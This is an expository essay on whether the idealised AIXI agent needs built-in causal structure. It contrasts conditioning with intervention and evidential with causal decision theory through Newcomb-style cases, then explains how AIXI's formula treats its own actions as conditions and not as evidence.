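# Causation in AIXI: whether a universal Bayesian agent needs built-in causal structure

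## Conditioning, intervening and the agent's loop of action and percept

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal decision-making agent. AIXI weighs every hypothesis that a computer program can express, updates those weights as data come in, and uses the resulting predictions to pick the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but researchers use it as a limiting case. They prove theorems about what an agent with unlimited computing power would do, then ask which theorems also hold for agents that people could build.

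AIXI contains no explicit account of cause and effect, which at first sight is a serious gap. A predictor learns which things tend to occur together, but an agent choosing between actions needs to know what would happen if it took each one. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, holds that every account of rational behaviour takes this knowledge for granted. For an agent that only predicts, a designer may have to build causal structure in, the agent may pick it up by acting, or good enough prediction may make it unnecessary.

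### Actions, percepts and the two rules

In AIXI, the agent takes an action, the world returns a percept, and the cycle repeats. A percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Suppose the agent can either press a lamp's button or wait. It then observes whether the lamp is lit or dark, and receives a reward of 1 for lit and 0 for dark. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, such as press, lit, 1, wait, dark, 0.

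Two rules generate such a history: the agent's policy and the environment. The policy gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. "Press if the lamp was dark last time, otherwise wait" is a policy, and so is "press with probability 0.8, whatever has happened". The environment gives the probabilities of the next percept for every history and action. In one possible environment, the button works nine times out of ten and the lamp never lights by itself.

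Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the probability of a whole history as a product in which the two rules alternate. With π for the policy, ν for the environment, a for actions and e for percepts, the first two steps look like this:

π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂)

When the policy that presses with probability 0.8 interacts with the lamp with the unreliable button, the history "press, lit, wait, dark" has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.144. The policy contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to this product, and the environment contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) interprets the environment's contribution as the probability of the percepts with the actions held fixed. The environment ν assigns no probability to the pressing itself.

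Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this picture dualistic because the agent is separate from its environment and influences it only through actions, and the environment has no other information about the agent. The picture is accurate for a chess program but less accurate for a robot whose circuits are part of the world it predicts.

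### Seeing a low barometer and making one

A barometer is the standard illustration of the difference between prediction and action. In a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a drop in air pressure causes the mercury in the barometer to fall and, shortly afterwards, a storm to arrive. Someone who sees low mercury should expect a storm, but someone who forces the mercury down by hand has no reason to change their forecast.

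Someone who reads a low barometer and someone who forces its mercury down by hand both know that the mercury is low. Normally the air pressure sets the mercury, so the reading carries information about the pressure and, through it, about the storm. When someone sets the mercury by hand, the reading carries information about that action instead. Conditioning, written P(y | x), means updating beliefs on x as evidence. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), means setting x from outside, so that its value reveals nothing about its usual causes. An agent that confused the two would act like the people in Pearl's examples, who stay away from the doctor to make serious illness less likely or tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

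The do-operator makes the difference exact. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it in 1993, at first under the name "Set".) It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no loops. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable, each being the probability of that variable given its direct causes:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

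Intervening on one variable removes its factor and substitutes the chosen value wherever that variable appears in the remaining factors, which are otherwise unchanged.

With two variables the arithmetic is short. Let the pressure be low on 20% of days. The barometer is a poor one, and its mercury falls on 90% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the rest. The graph has one arrow, from pressure to mercury, so the distribution is P(pressure) × P(mercury | pressure). Low pressure and fallen mercury coincide on 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of days, and the mercury falls without low pressure on 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Hence:

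P(low pressure | fallen mercury) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69

Intervening on the mercury removes the factor P(mercury | pressure). This leaves only P(pressure), so P(low pressure | do(fallen mercury)) = 0.2, the base rate of low pressure.

But the same joint distribution also factors as P(mercury) × P(pressure | mercury), where the probability of fallen mercury is 0.26 and the probability of low pressure given fallen mercury is 0.69. Deleting the mercury's factor from this version gives 0.69 as the probability of low pressure after the intervention, as if pushing down the mercury lowered the air pressure. Every frequency an observer could record is the same in both versions, which matters a good deal for an agent that only predicts. The direction of the arrow is information that the joint distribution doesn't contain. This is why Everitt and colleagues point out that the do-operator is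 undefined without a causal graph.

Sometimes the extra information makes no difference. If a coin toss set the mercury level each day, the mercury's factor would not depend on the pressure, and we would learn no more about the pressure from seeing the mercury low than from forcing it low. Randomized drug trials rely on this when they assign treatments by chance.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three kinds. Questions of association, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease, need P(y | x). Questions of intervention, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, need P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions are retrospective, such as whether the aspirin stopped the headache or it would have gone away anyway. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other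 two kinds, but no amount of passive observation settles what an intervention would do. Pearl notes, however, that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and AI planners learn them by exercising their available actions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) accordingly lists multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payouts, under intervention. AIXI also acts while it learns, so Pearl's limit on passive learners does not directly apply to it.

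### Two ways to score an action

Decision theory has its own version of the split. In a single choice, the agent takes an action a, receives a percept e, and values the percept at u(e). There may also be a hidden state s, which the agent cannot see and which may influence its action, its percept or both. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action with the largest sum, over all percepts, of u(e) times the probability of e if it takes a. In the dualistic picture, the environment gives that probability directly. When a hidden state influences the action, Everitt and colleagues explain, it is no longer obvious which probability to use, and there are two main candidates.

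Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as evidence:

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

Causal decision theory (CDT) treats it as an intervention:

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The formulas differ in one term because under EDT the agent updates its belief about the hidden state on its own action, and under CDT it does not. Defenders of CDT argue that an action under my control should not change my beliefs about things it doesn't affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* argues that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not just at evidence of one. Defenders of EDT reply that if people in one hidden state take the action more often than people in another, then taking it is evidence about the hidden state, regardless of what causes what. When the action is equally likely in every hidden state, P(s | a) equals P(s) and the two formulas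 agree.

*Causal Models* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives an example with the same numbers as the barometer above. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on a fifth of days, but she cannot feel it. The deficiency raises both her probability of eating a banana and her probability of getting a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. Eating a banana does not affect her chance of a migraine. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she does not. EDT therefore scores eating at about −12 and abstaining at about −2.4, and recommends abstaining. Under intervention the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way, so CDT scores eating at −4.2 and abstaining at −5.2, and recommends eating.

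### The boxes and the kitten

Most people find CDT's advice to Cheryl sensible. They disagree much more about the case that started the modern dispute, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

A predictor with an excellent record examines a person and forecasts what they will do. The person may then take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds a thousand dollars. The opaque box holds a million dollars if the predictor expected the person to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected them to take both. Its contents are fixed before the person chooses.

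EDT recommends taking one box, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. CDT recommends taking both, because that yields a thousand dollars more whatever the opaque box contains, and the choice cannot change the earlier prediction. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one, with nearly half committed to neither. Neal (2026) writes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of argument have not produced a consensus. He thinks two boxes is right in any version people could actually stage, where the predictor works from statistical patterns and is often wrong. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts, and then even CDT recommends one box, because the person deciding might be the simulation.

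The smoking-lesion problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) credits to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, supports the opposite conclusion. Smoking does not cause cancer in this problem, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. EDT recommends that someone who would enjoy smoking refrain, since smoking is evidence of the lesion, while CDT recommends smoking, since it doesn't affect whether the person has the lesion.

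Everitt and colleagues find the story confusing because everyone knows that smoking does cause lung cancer, so they use the toxoplasmosis problem instead. In this version, a parasite makes its hosts both fond of cats and ill. The agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting it is enjoyable and cannot cause an infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. EDT recommends not petting the kitten, while CDT recommends petting it.

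Sjölander (2026) observes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that, to a statistician, the smoking lesion problem is ordinary confounding. In his model, the lesion has no influence on a person's decision theory or beliefs, and these completely determine what an EDT or CDT agent does. The lesion can then affect smoking only if some people in the population follow neither theory, so the correlation that is supposed to worry the agent comes from people who decide differently from the agent.

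In both problems, a hidden state is correlated with the agent's action, and the action has no causal effect on that state. Yet *Functional Decision Theory* argues that the agent who ends up best off takes one box and smokes, a combination that neither theory recommends.

### Where the probabilities come from

Both formulas take the distribution P as given. A Bayesian agent that doesn't know P starts with many hypotheses about it and gives each one a prior weight. When an observation arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The new weights are the posterior. To predict, the agent averages the hypotheses' predictions using the current weights. This weighted average is called a Bayesian mixture.

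The method leaves open which hypotheses to include and how to weight them. Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, connect it with two old maxims: Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations, and Occam's preference for the simplest. Solomonoff keeps every program and gives the short ones more weight. For a string of data x, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) states the prior as

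M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output, on some fixed universal computer, begins with x. Lengths are in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability of the next symbol b is the ratio M(xb) / M(x): the weight of the programs that got everything right so far and go on to print b, divided by the weight of all that got everything right so far. The programs must come from a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding one. It may fall short of one, since some programs stop printing, and a "semimeasure" is a distribution with this slack in it.

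Each program in this sum either matches the data or drops out. Solomonoff induction has several definitions with the same key properties, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) notes, and an update is easier to follow with the one in which each hypothesis assigns probabilities. Suppose an agent watches the lamp without pressing the button and compares two hypotheses, whose program lengths are invented for this example. The first, at 10 bits, is that the lamp alternates, starting lit. The second, at 7 bits, is that each flash is a fair coin toss. The prior weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻⁷, so the coin hypothesis starts out eight times as credible. The lamp then goes lit, dark, lit. Alternation gave that sequence probability 1 and the coin gave it 1/8, so the two hypotheses are now equally credible. Three more alternating observations put alternation ahead by eight to one, with a posterior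 of 8/9 if these are the only two candidates. The mixture then predicts "lit" for the seventh observation with probability 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 0.94.

The full version has infinitely many hypotheses, and no program can compute it exactly, though one can approach M(x) from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states a strong guarantee for the universal mixture, the weighted average of all hypotheses in Solomonoff's class. If a computable process generates the data, the mixture's predictions become accurate after enough observations, even if the observer does not know beforehand what kind of process it is.

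Solomonoff's predictor observes a string without influencing it, so its convergence guarantee doesn't cover the effects of interventions. AIXI puts a similar prior on environments that take actions as inputs, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward in the resulting mixture.

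## Whether decision theory needs causation: the dispute before AIXI, 1954 to 1994

EDT and CDT both start from probabilities and utilities that the agent already has. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive these probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts. His formula for expected utility has no causal terms, but applying it requires a causal judgement when listing the states.

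### Savage's states

In Savage's framework, a state is a way the world might be, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Taking an umbrella, for example, assigns "dry but encumbered" to both rain and sunshine. The agent has probabilities for states and preferences over acts, but no probabilities for acts. Savage proved that if the preferences obey certain postulates, they rank acts by expected utility, with unique probabilities for the states. *Context-dependent Utilities* (2015) points to a problematic assumption outside the postulates, that every outcome has a "constant act" that produces it in all states. For example, some act would have to leave the agent soaked by rain even in states where the sky is clear.

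The framework also requires that the agent have no control over the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what goes wrong otherwise with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose the student values passing at 10 and studying at −1.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 1 in each column, so it dominates studying, meaning that it is better in every state. The student therefore concludes that studying is wasted effort, but this ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. If the probability of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.3 without, then studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8, and not studying has an expected value of 3.

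To repair the table within Savage's framework, the student needs states that studying cannot change. Assuming that studying never makes anyone fail, three will do:

| | Would pass either way (0.3) | Would pass only with study (0.6) | Would fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Dominance no longer applies, and the expected utilities are again 8 and 3. But each of these states is a claim about what studying would bring about, so the student has to think causally before writing the table.

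In Newcomb's problem, Savage's formula recommends taking one box if the states need only be probabilistically independent of the acts, and both boxes if they must be causally independent. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever way the person chooses. If the states are "million in the opaque box" and "opaque box empty", taking both boxes dominates. The choice doesn't affect what is in the box, but it is correlated with it, so these states are only causally independent of the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia also sets the problem out with the states "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", which have the same probabilities whatever the person does. With these states, the formula gives 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 for one box and 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000 for both. But they are not causally independent of the choice, because the predictor has already made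 the prediction and the person's choice now determines whether it is right.

### Jeffrey's propositions

Jeffrey, the source of the barometer example, made the choice of states unnecessary in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, and a single probability function covers them all. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σₛ P(S | A) · U(S & A)

where the sum runs over any set of states of which exactly one must hold. In the exam case, this gives 8 and 3 straight from the first table. In Newcomb's problem it gives $900,000 and $101,000 with either set of states; Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works through the version with the box's contents. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, counts it as an improvement on Savage that the formula still applies when states depend probabilistically on acts. It also needs no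 causal notion. Some of Jeffrey's contemporaries avoided causation because nobody could define it in terms of observable events, whereas Jeffrey wanted an economical theory.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem for this theory. It concerns preferences over a set of propositions in which any proposition that the agent doesn't rule out can be split further. Under the central axiom, called averaging, if A and B cannot both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank between them. Given this and some further axioms, there are a probability function P and a value function V such that the agent prefers one proposition to another exactly when the first has a higher V.

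The theorem does not usually settle what the agent believes. Set the value of a certainty at 0, and suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.5, with value 1 for rain and −1 for no rain. The same preferences fit an agent who gives rain a probability of 0.6, with values of about 0.83 and −1.25, if the rest of the second agent's probabilities and values follow the same pattern:

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + cV(A)) and V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + cV(A)), here with c = 0.2

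This works as long as 1 + cV(A) stays positive for every proposition. The preferences determine the probabilities uniquely only if the agent's values have no upper or lower limit.

The theorem also doesn't show that evidential choice is rational. V ranks every proposition, including ones about the weather, by how welcome the news of its truth would be. Evidential choice requires a separate principle, that an agent should perform the act that would be the best news. Brad Armendt later proved a representation theorem for CDT, and James Joyce proved one that yields either theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the formula. Later theorems derive a causal model from the agent's preferences.

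### The causal reply

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision asks what would happen if they performed each act. They therefore replace P(S | A) with the probability that S would hold if the agent did A, an idea that Robert Stalnaker had suggested to David Lewis in a 1972 letter. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the million would be there is then the same whether the agent takes one box or two, so the formula recommends taking both. In the philosopher Kevin Dorst's account of their definition, a state is causally independent of a choice between A and B when it would hold under A if and only if it would hold under B.

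For some acts, there may be no fact about what would have happened. If I never toss a coin, perhaps it is neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, and then the probabilities in the formula need not add up to one. Brian Skyrms and Lewis avoid the difficulty by putting the causal information into the states. For Lewis, a state is a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. The columns of the second exam table are simple examples. Skyrms lets K stand for everything the agent cannot influence and C for what the agent can influence:

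EU(A) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_C P(C | K & A) · U(C & K & A)

The weights P(K) stay the same whichever act the agent considers. Joyce's version instead moves probability from possible worlds where the agent does not perform the act to nearby worlds where the agent does. Causal relations determine which worlds are nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that all these versions agree when a case meets their background assumptions.

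Huttegger remarks that Lewis stays close to Savage, and CDT in this form is Savage's theory with the causal judgement made explicit. But the formula gives no way to obtain the hypotheses K or their probabilities, so an agent with no causal beliefs could not use it. The more common objection to CDT is that one-boxers end up richer, and the philosopher Arif Ahmed has since argued against it using sequences of choices.

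### When a tickle is enough

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT already gives the same answer as causal decision theory, provided the agent knows why it is inclined to act. In Cheryl's case, EDT advised against eating a banana because eating one was evidence of a potassium deficiency that she could not feel. Suppose instead that the deficiency gives her a craving that she notices, and that nothing else connects the deficiency to her eating. She has the craving on 90% of deficient days and 10% of other days.

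Once Cheryl feels the craving, the probability that she is deficient is 0.69 whether or not she eats the banana. Her chance of a migraine is 0.65 either way, so EDT scores eating at −12.1 and abstaining at −13.1. On days without a craving, the scores are −1.4 and −2.4. EDT now recommends the banana every day, as CDT does. Statisticians say that the craving "screens off" the deficiency from the act. Philosophers call such a signal a "tickle" and this argument the "tickle defence".

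Most people don't feel a craving before every choice. Eells replied that rational people always have something that serves the same purpose, because a hidden cause can influence their choice only through their beliefs and desires, which they know. This knowledge is called a "metatickle". Lewis accepted that no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes such self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who lack it. Paul Horwich objected that someone may know that her beliefs and desires produce her choice without knowing how.

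Skyrms found a difficulty that remains even if one grants Eells his assumptions. He modelled a deliberating agent as repeatedly adjusting the probability that she will take both boxes, raising it when two-boxing has the higher V and lowering it when one-boxing does. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher V whenever the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. As the agent becomes surer of what she will do, she learns more about her own motives, and this difference shrinks. An agent who starts out undecided therefore moves towards one-boxing until the difference falls to 0.001. If she went any further, two-boxing would have the higher V and she would turn back. She ends up almost certain that she will take one box but never fully decides to, whereas one-boxing is not even permissible under CDT.

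Huttegger avoids this by changing one assumption. In Skyrms's model, the gap depends only on how sure the agent is of her choice, so she stops learning about herself when the two acts tie. Huttegger lets her keep learning until no correlation is left. She may lean towards one box at first, but she always ends up taking two. This requires her to act with what he calls integrity, meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her values and the decision rule she accepts. If she thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does, the correlation may survive and EDT may still recommend one box. So the defence works when every link between the hidden state and the act runs through something the agent knows about herself, or when any remaining link is too weak to change her choice.

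### Probabilities for one's own acts

Skyrms's deliberator has a probability for her own choice. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that almost anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things one can bring about as one pleases. Isaac Levi developed this view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", and defended it against the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007).

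If they are right, EDT has a problem, because the textbook definition of P(S | A) is P(S & A) / P(A), which is undefined when A has no probability. An evidentialist can avoid this only by treating conditional probabilities as basic. CDT seems safer, since its formula uses only the probabilities of states, but these may depend on what the agent expects to do. In a case that Gibbard and Harper took from literature, a man knows that Death has an appointment with him at midnight, in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death is good at predicting where he will be. The surer he becomes that he will stay in Damascus, the more strongly CDT recommends Aleppo, and vice versa.

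In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek reconstructs Levi's main argument. Suppose a rational agent has probabilities for her options. She must be certain that she will choose rationally, so she regards only the rational options as possible. But an option she is certain not to take is not really one of her options. All her remaining options are therefore rational, and a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out.

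Hájek rejects several of these steps. Rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if they are, they may not yet have worked out which option is rational, and working that out is the point of deliberating. And someone who is sure she will order the red wine can still order the white.

He also argues that the gaps in probability would spread to other events. If I am choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday and know that my wife will worry if and only if I go to Iraq, then I can have no probability for her worrying either. People also seem to have probabilities for their own choices while they are still deliberating. When one of two universities competing for someone raises its salary offer by $10,000, that person will think they are more likely to accept it.

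Part of the disagreement is about what a probability is. In one tradition, an agent's probability for an event is the odds at which they would bet on it, but someone offered a bet on their own act can win by choosing the act accordingly. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, Liu and Price hold that the thesis that agents cannot assign probabilities to acts they are deliberating about is true on a practical model of belief like this one, taken from Frank Ramsey, and that a trivial extension of the model makes it false. Hájek's case against the thesis seems stronger to me as a claim about what people can coherently believe, but it does not follow that a decision procedure has to use beliefs about the agent's own acts.

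### Conditioning on an intervention

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists was misplaced. Both camps can calculate expected utility with ordinary conditional probabilities, as Jeffrey did. They differ over whether to condition on the act itself or on an intervention that brings the act about.

To condition in the second way, one adds a variable to the causal graph with an arrow into the act. This variable is independent of the act's usual causes and, when switched on, overrides them and sets the act. The probability that Cheryl gets a migraine is 0.65 conditional on her eating a banana, but 0.26 conditional on an intervention that makes her eat one. The second figure is P(migraine | do(banana)). Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* likewise argues that probabilities after an intervention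 can be treated as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. This approach still relies on causal assumptions. The answer is 0.26 only because the new variable has no connection with the deficiency, which is an assumption built into the graph.

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects to the proposal because an agent may have no interventions available. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the person's disposition fully determines the choice, and the predictor errs only because the evidence about that disposition is imperfect. Nothing overrides the usual causes, yet the person still has a decision to make, as a robot would. Even when interventions are available, they may be the wrong events to consider. A random electrical fluctuation in someone's muscles could move their hand to one box independently of their disposition. This would technically be an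 intervention, but the person has no control over it.

The remaining problem, which Schwarz takes from Reuben Stern, arises when the agent is unsure which causal model is right. Suppose the agent considers two models equally likely. The intervention and a good outcome each have probability 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second. Both models treat the two events as independent, so the agent is certain that intervening does not affect the outcome. Yet the intervention is evidence for the first model, so conditioning on it raises that model's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent who conditions on the intervention will therefore choose it because of a spurious correlation. Any agent that spreads its belief over several hypotheses runs this risk if the hypotheses assign probabilities to its own actions.

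Stern's solution is to calculate expected utility within each causal model and then average the results, using weights that the act does not change. This is the formula of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Schwarz adds that this formula makes interventions redundant. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box can contain the million in one model and nothing in the other. Taking both boxes is better in each model, even if the agent conditions on the ordinary act rather than on an intervention.

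### The computer best left alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues for CDT from a case with no predictor and no hidden common cause. Your computer usually works but sometimes freezes, and you know nothing about repairing computers. You should leave it alone, because tampering will make it less likely to work and leaving it alone will not change how likely it is to work.

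A numerical version uses a machine that works exactly when a dial matches a hidden setting. The setting is equally likely to be up or down, and the dial normally matches it 90% of the time. Forcing the dial into either position breaks the link and lowers the chance of a match to 50%. CDT represents leaving the machine alone as no intervention, so the chance stays at 90% and both reasons hold.

In Jeffrey's framework, the overall probability that the machine works is a weighted average of its probabilities given each act. If you give tampering a probability of 0.2, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving the machine alone then raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.9, which contradicts the first reason. Vassend proves that the conflict is general and arises even if the agent has no actual probabilities for acts, as long as some assignment would be consistent with its other beliefs.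 The exception is an assignment that gives tampering a probability of zero, because the average is then 0.9 and both reasons are true.

EDT still gives the right advice here, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend objects that EDT cannot reproduce the reasoning, and that it prevents you from basing your overall probability on experience. If the computer has frozen about once every three weeks, you would naturally put the chance of a week without trouble at two-thirds, before thinking about repairs. But an evidentialist can reply that you collected this record while leaving the computer alone, so two-thirds estimates the probability given that you leave it alone, which is the probability EDT uses.

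Vassend also considers an evidentialist who borrows Glymour and Meek's extra variable and defines the probabilities given each act to match the results of intervening. This produces the right ranking, but it requires two probability distributions, one for the undisturbed machine and one for the machine with the agent acting on it, and Vassend sees no evidential reason to keep both. If evidentialists may choose their conditional probabilities however they like, they can set P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)) and agree with CDT about the smoking lesion. The two theories then differ only if there are limits on how an agent may arrive at its probabilities of outcomes given acts.

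## How AIXI treats its own actions, 2000 to 2005

EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities of outcomes given acts an agent should use. For these probabilities, AIXI uses a fixed rule that Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and restated in several papers and a book over the next five years. The rule assigns no probabilities to the agent's own actions, so the agent never treats a choice it has made as evidence about the world.

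### The decision formula

Suppose AIXI has completed steps 1 to k − 1 and will stop after step m. In the notation used here, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines its next action as

aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−length of q)

The last sum runs over every program q that prints the percepts e₁…eₘ when it receives the actions a₁…aₘ. The actions and percepts before step k come from the agent's real history, and "argmax" picks the action that maximizes the rest of the formula.

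The formula is easiest to read from right to left. As in Solomonoff's prior, short programs weigh more, and a program drops out of the sum once it prints a wrong percept. The weights of the remaining programs determine the probability of each possible future. Strictly, one should divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the history, but Hutter omits this total because it is the same for every candidate action.

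The bracket adds up the rewards along one possible future. Hutter's example is a series of chess games in which the agent gets a reward of 1 only for winning a game. An agent that considered only the next reward would play very badly, because almost every move has the same immediate reward of zero.

The maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses its actions but not its percepts. At each step it takes the best available action and averages over the percepts that might follow. The maximum over aₖ₊₁ is to the right of the sum over eₖ because the agent can see eₖ before it chooses aₖ₊₁. Programs for games of chance use the same procedure, called "expectimax".

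Hutter reaches the formula in two stages. He first assumes that the designer knows the true environment's probabilities for possible futures. The resulting agent, AIμ, maximizes expected reward by construction. He then replaces the true probabilities, which a designer rarely knows, with the weighted sum over programs.

According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), this sum generalizes Solomonoff's prior "by including actions". Solomonoff's programs print a string without outside input, whereas AIXI's programs repeatedly read an action as input and print a percept. One short program for the lamp prints "lit" after each press and "dark" after each wait. Its length, and therefore its weight, is the same whether the agent presses in a steady rhythm or in a pattern that would take a thousand bits to describe, because the pattern comes from outside the program.

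### Percepts given actions

These programs are deterministic, but Hutter's original paper shows that AIXI can equally well use hypotheses that assign probabilities. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write such a hypothesis with a double bar:

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

This is the probability that the environment ν produces the percepts e₁…eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. In his early papers, Hutter instead underlines the percepts and leaves the actions plain to show that the actions are conditions.

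Such an environment is a chronological semimeasure if it meets two requirements. Percepts must not depend on later actions, so any two action sequences that agree up to step t must give the same probabilities for the percepts up to step t. And whichever action the agent takes, the probabilities of the possible next percepts must not add up to more than one:

Σ_eₜ ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≤ ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁)

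AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one, as they can in Solomonoff's prior. In AIXI, however, the size of the shortfall can depend on the action, because some programs keep running as long as the agent waits but halt when it presses a button.

AIXI's universal mixture ξ is a weighted average of all the chronological semimeasures that a program can approximate from below:

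ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The mixture gives each environment ν a weight w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Up to a constant factor, this mixture equals the sum over deterministic programs. A random environment corresponds to a family of deterministic programs that share a core but each include a different list of coin tosses. With three tosses there are eight such programs, each three bits longer than the core, so their weights add up to the weight of the core alone.

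The double bar differs from ordinary conditioning. The lamp's button works nine times in ten, and an agent might press it once, then press again only if the lamp stayed dark. An observer who learns that this agent pressed twice can infer that the first press failed, so P(lit after the first press | press, press) = 0. But ν(lit after the first press ‖ press, press) is still 0.9, because the second press comes too late to affect the first result.

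Leike and Hutter warn that an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, despite the word "conditional" in its technical name. If the button always works and the lamp never lights by itself, ν(lit ‖ press) and ν(dark ‖ wait) are both 1, so the values of the possible one-step histories add up to 2, whereas a joint distribution would have to divide a total of 1 between pressing and waiting.

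What ν does contain is a prediction for each step, and multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole percept sequence:

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ)

This product contains only the environment's factors from the alternating product for a complete history. *Influence tests I* (2009), on whether one sequence influences another, defines the same product under the name "instantaneous causal semimeasure".

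### Learning from percepts but not from actions

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) distinguishes an environment's prior weight w_ν from its posterior weight after a given history. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

w_ν(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = w_ν · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Before rescaling, each step multiplies the weight of ν by ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ), in which the action aₜ appears only as a condition. The update has no factor for the probability of aₜ itself, because ν doesn't assign probabilities to actions.

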